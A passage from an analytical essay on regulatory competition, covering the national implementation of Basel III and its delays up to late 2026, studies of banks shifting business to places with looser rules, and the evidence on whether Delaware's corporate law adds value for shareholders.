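| Countercyclical buffer, which national authorities raise during credit booms | None | 0 to 2.5% |
| Surcharge for the largest global banks | None | 1% to 3.5% |
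| Leverage ratio | None | 3% |

All of these except the leverage ratio are shares of risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with a bank's total exposures, so an optimistic risk model doesn't reduce the capital it requires.

The 2017 changes were aimed mainly at banks' own risk models. The most contested change, the output floor, stops a bank's models from cutting its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. In the Basel Committee's worked example, the floor raises the capital a bank needs from about 6 to about 8. The package also has new rules for market risk, the risk of losses on the securities and derivatives that a bank trades, which bankers call the FRTB (Fundamental Review of the Trading Book). Members were supposed to apply the package from January 2023 and phase in the floor over five years.

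### Enforcement without penalties

The accords are not treaties, and no court can enforce them. The supervisors on the committee promise to put the standards into their own rules, but national agencies and legislatures decide whether that happens. The committee relies mostly on publicity to encourage compliance. It shows each member's progress on a colour-coded dashboard (Basel Committee, *RCAP on timeliness*, 2025) and grades members' rules on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". In December 2025 it judged Britain "largely compliant", one step below the top, on a rule about stable funding (Crowdfund Insider, *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio*, 2025).

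There is no penalty for a bad grade from the Basel Committee. In 2014 the committee gave the EU's capital rules its second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives with companies, governments and pension funds. The EU kept the exemption despite the rating.

### Countries that went above the minimum

The accords set a minimum, and after 2008 several countries chose to exceed it. Switzerland set a 10% core ratio for its largest banks, and Sweden announced in 2011 that its four biggest banks would need 12% common equity from 2015, compared with 7% for the Basel III minimum plus the conservation buffer. The United States required a leverage ratio of 5% for its largest banking groups, against the international 3%, until regulators relaxed the rule in 2025.

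Britain had to negotiate with the EU for the right to set capital requirements above the Basel III minimum. In 2011 a government commission led by the economist John Vickers recommended 10% common equity for large banks' British retail arms. That year the European Commission proposed to write Basel III into EU law as a single standard that left member states little room to go higher. British officials argued that British taxpayers would pay if the banks failed, so Britain should decide how safe they had to be. In May 2012 EU finance ministers agreed on a compromise that let national authorities add a buffer of up to 3% on all of a bank's exposures, and up to 5% on domestic ones, without asking the Commission first.

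The British government wanted stricter rules than its neighbours, even though London was competing for some of the world's most mobile financial business. It had rescued two of the country's largest banks less than four years earlier. This fits Haufler and Maier's model, in which a government worried about paying for failed banks sets its capital requirement higher than its neighbours would like.

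That caution has since faded. Outside the EU, Britain can set any requirement it likes, and by July 2026 the Bank of England had cut its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 capital needs from 14% to about 13%. The Bank made the cut while warning that several shocks hitting at once had become more likely (Holloway, 2026, *Bank of England Capital Rules Eased as Stability Risks Mount*).

### The delays of 2025

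Most of the large members missed the 2023 start date. In July 2023, American regulators published a draft that would have raised the affected banks' common equity requirements by an estimated 16%. Banks campaigned against it. A softer plan in 2024 would have cut the increase to 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), but regulators adopted neither plan.

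Other countries then began to wait for the Americans. In January 2025 the PRA postponed Britain's version by a year, to January 2027. In February, according to the trade paper Investment Executive, Canada's supervisor indefinitely suspended its remaining increases in the output floor because it didn't know when other countries would finish their reforms. It promised banks at least two years' notice before resuming the increases.

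The EU put most of the package into force in January 2025 but extended its deadline for the floor from 2028 to 2032 and postponed the market-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission consulted on up to three years of further relief in areas where other countries had departed from the standard or planned to, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*.

Even so, the Basel Committee (2025) gave a fairly upbeat assessment in October 2025. It reported that the final standards had come into effect in more than 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions within a year, and that about 80% now applied the new credit-risk rules and the output floor. These figures weight all jurisdictions equally, regardless of their banking assets, so the United States counts as much as Luxembourg. Eight of the 27 are EU countries that share one rulebook, and they probably account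 for most of the year's progress.

Michaud (2026), in *Resilience and reliability guiding Basel III implementation*, gives a less reassuring account. Michaud, executive director of the European Banking Authority, which writes detailed banking rules for the EU, attributes the British delay and the EU's suspension of its market-risk rules to the lack of an American rule. He warns that delay in one place can lead others to delay too, or to reconsider the content of their rules. He also notes that Asian countries were among the first and most thorough in adopting the package. Singapore began in July 2024 and Hong Kong in January 2025. Their regulators write more about growth in their annual reports than those in London, Brussels or Washington, so a strong growth mandate evidently doesn't rule out applying an international standard on time.

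### The American proposals of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, American regulators replaced the 2023 draft with three proposals. The largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirement twice, once with standard risk weights and once with their own models, and must meet the higher figure. One proposal would have banks with at least $700 billion in assets calculate it only once, using standard methods, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The others would change the surcharge for the largest global banks and the risk weights that most other banks use.

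US regulators' plans would cut common equity requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for mid-sized banks and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to Fed estimates in Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the 4.8% includes changes to the Fed's annual stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, the Basel proposal alone would raise the largest banks' required capital by 1.6%, but three other recent rules would turn this into a net cut of 6%.

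The proposals are stricter than Basel III in one way and looser in another. They would stop banks from using their own models for loans, which Basel III still allows in many cases. But they would let banks use models for market risk with no output floor, and Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes the risk that other countries will relax their own rules in response.

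A simplified example shows why the floor matters to trading desks. Two banks have the same assets, but one is under the Basel standard and the other is under the American proposal. Under standard weights, their loans count as 800 and their trading as 200. The bank under the Basel standard can use its own model for loans, which gives 560, and both banks' models put trading at 120.

| | Basel standard | US proposal |
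| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 560 | 800 |
| Total with standard weights for trading | 760 | 1,000 |
| Total with models for trading | 680, which the floor raises to 725 | 920 |
| Saving from using models for trading | 35 | 80 |

The American bank needs more capital overall, but it gains more than twice as much from modelling its trading, a business in which New York, London and Paris compete directly.

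### The European and British response

In May 2026 the European Commission planned to start work later that year on permanent changes to its market-risk rules, to keep a level playing field with the US (Wilkes 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). It granted temporary relief in June. By October that relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer 2026).

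In April, the Bank of England was reviewing the American and European proposals before finishing its own rules on market-risk models, according to *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026). In September, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority was still having trouble following the Fed. It cited market-risk specialists who said that small differences in the American rules added up to a stronger incentive to use models. The rest of the British package affects banks differently, with Barclays expecting its risk-weighted assets to rise and Lloyds expecting to benefit, according to *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026).

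| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Changes to stress tests final since 30 September. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote on the Basel rules by the end of the year. |
| European Union | Most of the package in force. Output floor phasing in until 2032. Temporary relief on market risk, with permanent changes planned. |
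| United Kingdom | Package due to start in January 2027. The PRA was still adjusting its approach to market-risk models in September. |
| Canada | Increases in the output floor suspended in February 2025, with two years' notice promised before any restart. |
| Switzerland | Full package in force since January 2025. |

Even countries that have adopted the market-risk rules may still change them. Bank of Montreal and the Swiss bank UBS told a conference in September that they thought their regulators could still follow the softer American version, Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*.

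### Competition or correction?

Banks and some officials say that regulators are correcting rules that worked badly, and for the United States the evidence mostly supports them. Most of the US cut in capital requirements comes from reducing what the country had added to the Basel minimum, such as its stress tests and its own version of the surcharge on the largest banks. Some of the old risk weights also had perverse effects. The agencies say that a heavy capital charge on the right to collect mortgage payments had pushed banks out of a business that lightly regulated lenders now dominate. Officials gave domestic reasons for the changes. The ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) describes the aim as boosting lending. The OCC (2026), one of the three agencies, added that banks would still have substantially more capital than before the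 2008 crisis.

Although each US change looks modest alone, Fitch, a rating agency, warned in March that gradual easing of stress tests, leverage rules and risk weights could together erode banks' buffers. This is a reason to worry about safety, but it isn't evidence that the US was trying to attract banks from elsewhere. A new administration that wants lighter rules would probably have loosened them even without competition from other countries.

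The case for correction is weaker in Europe. Denise Bauer-Weiler of UBS Europe denies that the banks want a race to the bottom. Writing alongside Michaud in the magazine of Eurofi, a forum for the financial industry and its regulators, she argues that the market-risk rules are so complex, and so many countries have delayed them, that global standard setters should reconsider the whole design. She may be right about the design, although UBS would benefit from looser rules. But the EU had already written these rules into law before it postponed them, and it is changing them now because of what American banks will be allowed to do.

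Capital requirements are also largely origin-based, because a bank's home supervisor applies them to the whole group, including its foreign business. An American bank with a softer rule at home can therefore bring some of that advantage to London or Paris, as in Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, although its local subsidiaries must also meet local requirements. In the same issue, Eric Litvack of the French bank Société Générale argues that if major jurisdictions delay or dilute the standards, an EU that does not adjust would lock in a lasting disadvantage. He adds that European banks' common equity averages about 16% of risk-weighted assets, against about 13% for American banks. That comparison overstates the difference in strictness, since American banks' risk weights tend to be higher.

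The European and British changes meet most of the conditions for competitive deregulation. They came after the American delay, officials cited the United States as a reason, and the largest concessions are on trading, which can move abroad more easily than mortgages or loans to local businesses. I am less sure what the EU or Britain would have chosen without foreign competition, because they took the original rules from an international agreement and might never have written them alone. My best guess is that domestic politics drove most of the American loosening and that competition drove most of the European and British response, at least on market risk.

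The competition has been mild so far. No large member has proposed going below the minimums of 4.5% for common equity and 8% for total capital, and the European relief has changed little in practice. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that specialists expect even the newer, American-inspired changes to increase the use of models only slightly. The accords seem to have prevented undercutting on the headline ratios much better than on timetables, models and the output floor, where a country can loosen its rules without going below the minimums.

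The EU's next decision may help show whether competition between countries or lobbying by domestic banks is the better explanation. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, writes that the American rejection of the floor leaves the EU with difficult choices about its own. Relief only for trading would fit competition, since trading can move between countries. If the EU also lowered the floor for mortgages, which mostly stay in the country where the house is, lobbying would be the more likely explanation.

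## Do banks move their business to places with looser rules?

The Basel accords left much of banking law up to individual countries, and researchers have used the resulting differences to study where banks take their business. The main studies all find that banks move some business to places with looser rules. Most of the shifts are modest, and in the study with the strongest design they disappear after 2006.

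### Money, subsidiaries and headquarters

A bank based in a strict country has three ways to do more business in a loose one. It can lend to borrowers there from its head office, open or buy a subsidiary there (a separate company with its own capital and licence), or move its headquarters there.

These moves differ in how much they change who regulates a bank. Temesvary (2015), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, explains that American regulators cover the loans a bank makes abroad from the US, while the host country's regulators cover loans by its foreign subsidiary. The subsidiary is also subject to any capital rule that the home supervisor applies to the whole group. A bank replaces its home supervisor only by moving its headquarters.

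Researchers have mostly studied where banks put their money and subsidiaries. The studies below treat a bank's nationality as fixed, so they can't show how many banks would carry out a threat to move their head office.

Most of these studies measure strictness with World Bank surveys of regulators, which the economists Barth, Caprio and Levine turned into scores. The capital score reflects, for example, whether a bank must deduct unrealised losses from its capital. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011) point out in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* that it does not record the minimum capital ratio.

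### How much money moves

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied the foreign claims of banks from 26 mostly rich countries on borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. These claims include loans, bonds and shareholdings held by the banks' head offices and foreign subsidiaries. For each pair of countries, they compared the yearly growth in claims with the rules in both countries. They controlled for income, distance, language and any country characteristics that didn't change over the period.

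When a home country's capital rules scored one standard deviation stricter, its banks' foreign claims grew 1.05 percentage points a year faster. When the borrowers' country scored stricter by the same amount, claims on it grew 0.77 points more slowly. The average growth rate was 2.9%.

Suppose a country's banks have $1 trillion of claims abroad. At the average rate, they would add about $29 billion in a year. If capital rules at home were one standard deviation stricter, they would add about $39 billion. The extra $10 billion would be spread across all the countries where they lend, so any one of those countries might gain a few hundred million dollars.

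This figure is rough, because the estimate gives every pair of countries the same weight, whatever its size. Worldwide foreign claims rose from $1.1 trillion in 1987 to $34 trillion in 2007, or nearly 19% a year, so the pairs that accounted for most of the money were probably not typical.

The main weakness of the study is that rules may respond to flows of money as well as cause them. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each country's rules from other facts, including its latitude, its ethnic divisions and the average strictness of rules around the world. The results held, but latitude is also related to income and trade, which affect bank lending independently of regulation.

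### Why light rules are not enough

Lax rules attracted much more money to countries where lenders could rely on the law. Houston and colleagues scored the borrowers' countries on creditors' rights in bankruptcy, the security of property, and the sharing of credit information, then split the countries into a stronger and a weaker group.

The table gives the extra yearly growth in claims, in percentage points, when the lender's country scored one point stricter than the borrower's.

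| Type of rule | Borrower's country has strong institutions | Borrower's country has weak institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on banks' activities, such as insurance and property | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| Capital rules | 0.38 | 0.21 |

For limits on activities, the effect was about eleven times as large in the stronger group as in the weaker group, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. For capital rules, which the Basel accords cover, it was less than twice as large, so the finding about institutions is much weaker for those rules.

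Good institutions also attracted money in their own right. Lending from abroad grew about 6 points faster in countries whose protection of creditors was one standard deviation stronger. It grew only 1.2 points faster where banks' accounts were one standard deviation less transparent. If these figures reflect cause and effect, a government that wants foreign lending would gain far more from protecting lenders than from loosening its banking rules.

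A poor country with unreliable courts therefore can't expect to become a financial centre just by deregulating. Countries with strong legal systems, which include most financial hubs, are the most tempted to undercut other countries' rules. For this reason, Houston and colleagues suggest that international coordination should start with the large developed economies.

### Where banks open and buy subsidiaries

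The same study also examined 301 large banks and found that those from stricter countries were more likely to have subsidiaries in looser ones. When limits on bank activities were one standard deviation tighter at home, the chance of a bank having a subsidiary in a given country was about 6 percentage points higher. This is a very large effect, since the average chance was also about 6%. But the subsidiary data cover only 2008, and many of the banks may have opened their subsidiaries long before the surveyed rules existed.

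Takeovers give a better idea of timing. *Regulatory arbitrage and cross-border bank acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2013) analysed 916 deals between 1995 and 2012 in which a bank bought a majority stake in a foreign one. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter capital requirements, stronger supervision and tighter limits on activities than their targets' countries. Karolyi and Taboada later wrote in LSE Business Review that strict rules at home mattered more than lax rules abroad. Buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the most weakly regulated targets, which fits the finding that banks also care about institutions.

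Temesvary followed the most internationally active American banks in 82 countries from 2003 to 2013. The average chance that a bank would enter a given country within a year was 4.9%. That chance was 0.31 percentage points lower for each point by which the country's capital score was stricter than America's, and 1.3 percentage points lower for each point on a measure of disclosure and market discipline.

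Capital rules had no clear effect on whether banks left a country, but tighter limits on their activities raised the chance of leaving by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.8%. Yet American banks were also more likely to enter countries with tight limits on activities and then lent less there, which is hard to explain as arbitrage.

Temesvary tested the rules one at a time and reported only the versions in which the rule had a statistically significant effect. Some rules will pass such a test by chance, and readers can't see how many failed it, so these results are weaker evidence than they look.

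### Which office books the loan

Large companies often borrow from a group of banks through a "syndicated" loan, with each bank providing a share. A multinational bank can choose which of its offices books its share. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga, 2023) examines this choice for 214,230 loan shares from 42 banking groups between 1999 and 2014.

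The study compared the office that booked each share of a loan with the other offices the same bank could have used. The borrower, bank and loan are the same within each comparison, so they cannot explain the choice of office. This is much better than comparing countries, because a country with a strict regulator may also have unusual banks.

A location with capital rules one standard deviation stricter had 20.7% lower odds of getting the loan. For the average location in the sample, that would reduce the chance from 18% to about 15%. If a bank had 1,000 loan shares of $50 million each to place, the stricter location would lose about 32 of them, worth $1.6 billion.

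The effect was stronger for weakly capitalised banks, which gain the most from a lower requirement, and for borrowers with a credit rating. A bank's office in the borrower's own country usually has the best information about the borrower. When outsiders can easily judge the borrower, the bank gives up less by booking the loan elsewhere.

This kind of arbitrage was limited even at its peak in 2000, when about 8% of cross-border syndicated lending went through subsidiaries in countries with looser capital rules than the parent bank's home country.

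Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues split their data by period and found that banks favoured places with looser rules in 1999–2006 but not in 2007–2014. From 2008 to 2010, banks even favoured stricter places. One explanation is that banks had more capital after the crisis, with an average Tier 1 ratio 4.2 percentage points higher, and so had less to gain from lax rules. Another is that home countries had hired more supervisors, who could watch foreign offices more closely. The evidence for the capital explanation is stronger, because the effect of extra supervisors faded when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between the countries where loans were booked.

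This result should lower confidence that the older estimates still apply, since the data on bank flows stop in 2007. But the newer study covers only 42 groups, and about 70% of its loans have no recorded amount, so its main estimates count loans instead of dollars. The overall effect was also only weakly significant after the same control for fixed differences between countries.

A bank can also change which regulator supervises its loans while keeping the same customers. Temesvary found that where local supervisors were more powerful than American ones, lending by American banks' subsidiaries grew 1.2 percentage points more slowly for each point of difference in supervisory power, while lending directly from the US grew 3.4 percentage points faster. More of the loans to borrowers in those countries therefore came under American supervision.

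### Escaping costly rules or taking more risk?

Banks might move business abroad because rules at home block good investments, or to take risks that would ultimately fall on taxpayers. Karolyi and Taboada tried to distinguish these motives by looking at share prices when banks announced takeovers. If buyers were seeking reckless risks that destroy value, investors should react badly when a bank from a strict country buys one in a lax country.

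The target's shares rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, and so did the combined value of the two banks. Shares in the buyers' competitors also tended to rise, and the deals did not appear to make the banking system riskier. The two economists conclude that these deals were mostly a benign form of arbitrage, perhaps because targets gained from having a better-supervised parent.

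Share prices are an imperfect test of banks' motives, because shareholders also gain when a bank takes risks at taxpayers' expense. Evidence on risk in the wider financial system helps but doesn't settle the question. Karolyi and Taboada cite a study of 165 takeovers within the EU, which concluded that buyers were benefiting from other countries' safety nets. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Frame, Mihov and Sanz found that American banking groups with subsidiaries in weakly regulated countries became riskier and added more to the risk of the whole system.

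Lending standards provide more direct evidence. Ongena and colleagues studied 16 countries in central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the industry. They used surveys from 2005 and 2008 that asked firms whether a bank had refused them a loan or put them off applying. They also recorded which banks had branches in each town and averaged the strictness of the rules in those banks' home countries.

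For example, the Estonian town of Kuresaare had three branches of Swedish banks (two of Swedbank and one of SEB) and one of Nordea, a Finnish bank. Sweden scored 2 for supervision and Finland 1, so the town's score, averaged across the four branches, was 1.75. Comparing towns within a country let the economists separate the effect of the banks' home rules from the effect of local rules.

Tight limits on banks' activities at home were associated with easier lending abroad to firms without externally audited accounts. Such a firm was 6.9% less likely to be refused a loan in a town whose banks faced fairly tight limits at home than in a town where those limits were fairly light. The limits made no difference for firms with audited accounts. Capital rules had no significant effect in the main test. They seemed to push risk abroad only when supervision at home was weak, and that result was significant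 under only one of the three ways of weighting the banks.

Tighter rules at home did not always lead banks to take more risk abroad. In the published version of their paper, Ongena and colleagues report that lower barriers to new banks at home, which make that market more competitive, were also associated with laxer lending abroad.

The method's main weakness is that the surveys don't identify which bank refused a firm, so it assumes that firms borrow in their own town. A firm without audited accounts isn't necessarily a bad risk, either. Only 37% of the firms surveyed in Poland and Romania used outside auditors, and some of the extra lending may have gone to sound small businesses that other banks had neglected.

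Risk can also travel back to the home country. In *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures and risk-taking*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, Cuijpers and Vlahu (2026) analyse what happens when regulators relax limits on lending between parts of the same group. A parent bank can then draw on its foreign subsidiaries' resources and take more risk at home. The danger is greatest when the subsidiaries are large and well capitalised and face weaker rules on holding cash and similar assets. A host country with loose rules could therefore add to the risk in a stricter country without attracting any of that country's borrowers.

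### Did regulators loosen their rules in response?

All this evidence concerns the first of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions, that firms move in response to rules. The researchers took the rules as given and studied where the banks' business went, so they did not test the second condition, that governments set rules to influence those moves.

Changes in the rules themselves give little support to the idea of a race to the bottom. Houston and colleagues note that most countries tightened their limits on banks' activities between 1999 and 2006, even though looser limits attracted foreign money. Mexico and Belgium were among the exceptions. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues report that the gap between countries with strict and lax capital rules did not shrink significantly after the 2008 crisis. Still, governments might have tightened further if banks had been unable to shift their business,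 so these trends don't rule out competitive deregulation.

Banks can also move when no regulator loosens its rules. In the Bank of England model, this happens when the stricter regulator stops competing for banks that can relocate.

Rules that change together are equally weak evidence of competition, because governments also copy one another. The study of bank flows relies on only three surveys between 1998 and 2006, too few to show which government loosened its rules first.

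## Did competition for company charters make Delaware's law better or worse for shareholders?

An American company can change its legal home far more easily than a bank can change its supervisor, so company law should be a good place to see how competition affects rules. Delaware won the competition for companies about a century ago. Most of the evidence suggests that a company gains little or nothing by choosing Delaware over another state. Competition may still have helped or hurt shareholders, though, by changing the law in every state.

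### Why Delaware wants charters

A charter is the document with which a state creates a company. *The Delaware Delusion* (Anderson and Manns, 2015) estimates that about 60% of public companies had Delaware charters in 2009, although the state produces only about 0.4% of the country's output. Delaware had 13 times as many public company charters as California, even though California had about 43 times as many public company headquarters.

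In 2009 Delaware collected $767 million in business fees, a quarter of its budget. Eldar's *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* puts the most a company paid in annual franchise tax at $180,000. Many of these companies have little more than an address in the state, so they cost it almost nothing. Lawsuits over their affairs also bring work to local lawyers. The same money would matter much less to a state the size of California.

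Delaware's lawmakers also know that companies can leave, as a number have done since 2024. New Jersey was companies' favourite state for incorporating until its legislature limited managers' powers in 1911, according to a history by Christopher Grandy that Anderson and Manns cite. Delaware then took its place.

### Cary's argument and Winter's reply

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, argued in 1974 that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom. He thought the state raised revenue by holding managers to standards of care and fairness that were too low to protect shareholders. He wanted Congress to write federal rules for companies.

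The argument depends on who chooses the state. Shareholders can vote on a move only after the board has proposed one. A state that improved its law for shareholders at managers' expense would struggle to attract companies, because managers would not propose the move.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies that chose bad law. Suppose a company can earn $100 million a year for its shareholders, who want a return of 10%, so it is worth $1 billion. If lax law lets managers waste or take $10 million each year, investors will pay only $900 million. The company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same money. A rival could also buy it for a little over $900 million, replace the managers, move it to a state with better law and own a business worth $1 billion. Managers who want to keep their jobs would therefore choose good law, and states that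 want charters would supply it.

Winter's argument relies heavily on the threat of takeovers to keep managers honest, but states write many of the takeover rules. A state can please managers by making hostile bids harder, which weakens that threat. In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) accept that competition may work well where managers and shareholders want the same thing, but they expect it to fail on subjects such as takeovers, where managers' jobs are at stake.

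Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that both sides were wrong to assume states were racing for charters, because most states other than Delaware weren't trying to attract them. The pattern of charters supports their argument. Companies mostly choose Delaware or the state where they have their headquarters, and over 90% of public companies that leave their home state go to Delaware. Nevada has tried to compete, with limited success. The legal scholar Mark Roe sees Congress as Delaware's real rival, since it could replace state company law altogether. On Kahan and Kamar's view, American company law meets only half of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's test for competition, because firms choose among states but few states change their rules to attract them.

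### Comparing companies with Tobin's q

Researchers have tried to settle the argument by checking whether Delaware companies are worth more than others. Comparing stock market values would mostly show which companies are bigger, so many studies use Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If a company's shares and debts are worth $1.2 billion and its assets would cost $1 billion to replace, its q is 1.2, which means investors value the business at 20% more than the things it owns.

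Researchers then compare the average q of Delaware companies with that of other companies, controlling for differences such as size, industry and research spending. They treat any remaining gap as the possible effect of Delaware law.

Tobin's q has a serious weakness. Replacement costs are hard to find, so most researchers use the value of assets in the company's accounts instead. That figure leaves out much of what makes a modern business valuable, such as its reputation and its employees' skills. A software firm with $1 million of recorded assets and a market value of $10 million has a q of 10, whether its state's company law is good or bad.

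### The Delaware premium and its critics

The best-known study of this kind, Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), covered 4,481 public companies between 1981 and 1996. The average Tobin's q was 1.73 for Delaware companies and 1.65 for the rest, and the gap remained after Daines controlled for other differences. He estimated that Delaware law added up to 5% to a company's value. For a company worth $1 billion, that would be up to $50 million, nearly 300 times the top annual tax.

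Daines thought the premium came from takeovers, because Delaware companies were more likely to receive bids and to be bought. This would support Winter's view. But Daines did not separate hostile bids from friendly ones, and Bebchuk and colleagues point out that most acquisitions are friendly. A small difference in the law on hostile bids could hardly explain a large difference in friendly ones.

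They also noticed that the premium varied widely from year to year. Daines estimated it at 12% in 1986 and 5% in 1987, then 4% in 1991 and 12% in 1992, and the 5% and 4% estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. Delaware did not rewrite its company law between 1991 and 1992, so legal quality is unlikely to explain the jump. The relative share prices of different types of company often shift, which suggests that Delaware companies may be a different type from the rest.

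A large premium is a reason to suspect that Delaware companies differed from others in ways besides the law that governed them. If any company could add 5% to its value with some paperwork and a shareholder vote, those that didn't must have been unusual, perhaps because they had worse managers. That difference, rather than the law, could explain the gap in q. For example, New York law firms may steer their clients to Delaware, and the companies that hire those firms may have more ambitious managers. Bebchuk and Cohen found in a companion study that the usual financial data explained only 13% of the choice between Delaware and other states.

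Daines had tried to deal with this by looking only at mature companies, and by comparing companies that had gone public through equally prestigious banks. The premium remained in both tests, which makes his result harder to dismiss, but neither test shows why similar companies made different choices.

### What happens to share prices when companies move

Other researchers have measured how a company's share price changes on news that it will reincorporate, after adjusting for market-wide movements. This compares a company with itself, so permanent differences between companies matter less.

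Bebchuk and colleagues reviewed six such studies that used reliable methods. Roberta Romano's 1985 study found a gain of 4.18% across 150 companies. The largest study, by Randall Heron and Wilbur Lewellen in 1998, found a loss of 0.15% across 294 companies, too small to distinguish from zero. The average of all six, weighted by number of companies, is a gain of 1.16%, or about 0.3% without Romano's study.

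Companies choose when to move, and they often have other news at the time. In Romano's sample, 63 of the 150 were pursuing mergers and acquisitions, which tend to raise share prices anyway. Managers may also hold the vote when business is going well and shareholders are in a good mood. Heron and Lewellen removed companies that made other important announcements, such as a higher dividend, which may be one reason they found no gain.

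The results also varied with the reason for the move. Share prices fell when companies moved to Delaware to strengthen their takeover defences and rose when they moved to limit directors' liability in lawsuits. Investors seem to have liked some parts of Delaware's law and disliked others, as one would expect if competition for charters works well on some subjects and badly on others.

### The premium fades

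In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), Guhan Subramanian repeated Daines's analysis for public companies between 1991 and 2002, using a different estimate of replacement cost. In an early version of his results, the Delaware premium was 3% in 1991–1993 and 2% in 1994–1996. He found no premium after 1996.

Subramanian's explanation was that investors realised Delaware would let boards "just say no" to hostile bids after three Delaware companies fought them off. But Delaware's courts had largely settled this years earlier, and the bidders in those three cases had not asked the courts to intervene. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that a change in investors' awareness could have taken 2% off the value of Delaware companies.

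Later researchers using similar methods have disagreed about whether the premium came back. Kate Litvak found one in 2013, and Michal Barzuza and David Smith found one in 2014. Also in 2014, Martijn Cremers and Simone Sepe found that Delaware law added no value for investors and might reduce it. Eldar found a premium between 1995 and 2013, and objects that many of the moves in Cremers and Sepe's data were by financial firms going to Maryland, which has special rules for investment funds.

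### Mergers as a test

Anderson and Manns avoided both problems by studying mergers. When a company from one state buys a company from another, the target's assets come under the law of the buyer's state. If investors value Delaware law, a merger that brings assets under Delaware law should create more value than one that moves them out of it.

They examined 635 mergers between public companies from 2001 to 2011, each with a target worth at least $250 million. For each merger, they measured the change in the two companies' combined value over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for market movements. They controlled for company size, payment in cash or shares, and some other deal features. The last column below compares each group with mergers that took a target out of Delaware. Those mergers should have done worst if Delaware law is valuable.

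| Buyer | Target | Number of mergers | Change in combined value, compared with the last row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware | Other state | 113 | 0.20 points lower |
| Delaware | Delaware | 257 | 0.94 points lower |
| Other state | Other state | 125 | 0.35 points lower |
| Other state | Delaware | 140 | – |

Mergers that took assets out of Delaware did slightly better than the others, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Anderson and Manns conclude that investors place no important value, positive or negative, on Delaware law, and that the race-to-the-top and race-to-the-bottom theories both lack support.

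This is the cleverest test of the group, but it could miss a modest effect. The range of likely values for the gap between mergers into and out of Delaware runs from −1.47% to +1.11%. Only the target changes its law, and the target is usually the smaller company. If the target makes up a quarter of the combined value and Delaware law is worth 2%, moving it into Delaware would add 0.5% to the combined value and moving it out would subtract 0.5%. The gap would be 1%, which is inside the range. The test therefore counts strongly against a premium of 5%, but not against one of 1% or 2%.

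If Delaware law adds no value, companies must have another reason to choose it. Anderson and Manns think lawyers follow one another. In a survey they cite, more than 95% of lawyers who represented companies selling shares, or the banks helping them, were not comfortable with a company's home state unless they practised there. The most common reason for recommending Delaware was that investors knew its law. Investors seem to leave the choice to lawyers, who think they are following investors' wishes.

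### The largest companies

Rhee (2023), in *The Irrelevance of Delaware Corporate Law*, compared 281 Delaware companies with 132 from other states from 2015 to 2019. All were in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. He used six ratios, such as share price to earnings and company value to revenue, instead of Tobin's q, which he distrusts because investors and bankers rarely use it.

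The ratios of companies from other states were about the same as those of Delaware companies or slightly higher. On average, they were 4.1% higher when Rhee removed extreme values, 0.5% lower when he also removed negative values, and 6.2% higher when he narrowed the range further. Delaware companies' shares performed almost the same as the others' over the five years.

Rhee calls this conclusive proof that there is no premium, which goes too far. He checked size and industry separately, whereas most studies of q control for both at once, along with growth and debt. His results also depend on how he cleaned the data. In 2016, for example, companies from other states had price-to-earnings ratios 35% higher than Delaware companies in one version of the data and 0.4% higher in another. A method whose results vary that much can't detect a difference of 1% or 2%.

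He also argues that if Delaware law added even 1% to a company's value, hedge funds would buy shares in companies from other states and push them to move. Nobody seems to make money this way. This is good evidence against a large premium, but weaker evidence against a small one. For a $10 billion company, a 1% gain is $100 million, and a fund with 5% of the shares would get only $5 million. The fund would also have to pay for a campaign against a board that could refuse to propose the move.

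### Nevada's lenient law

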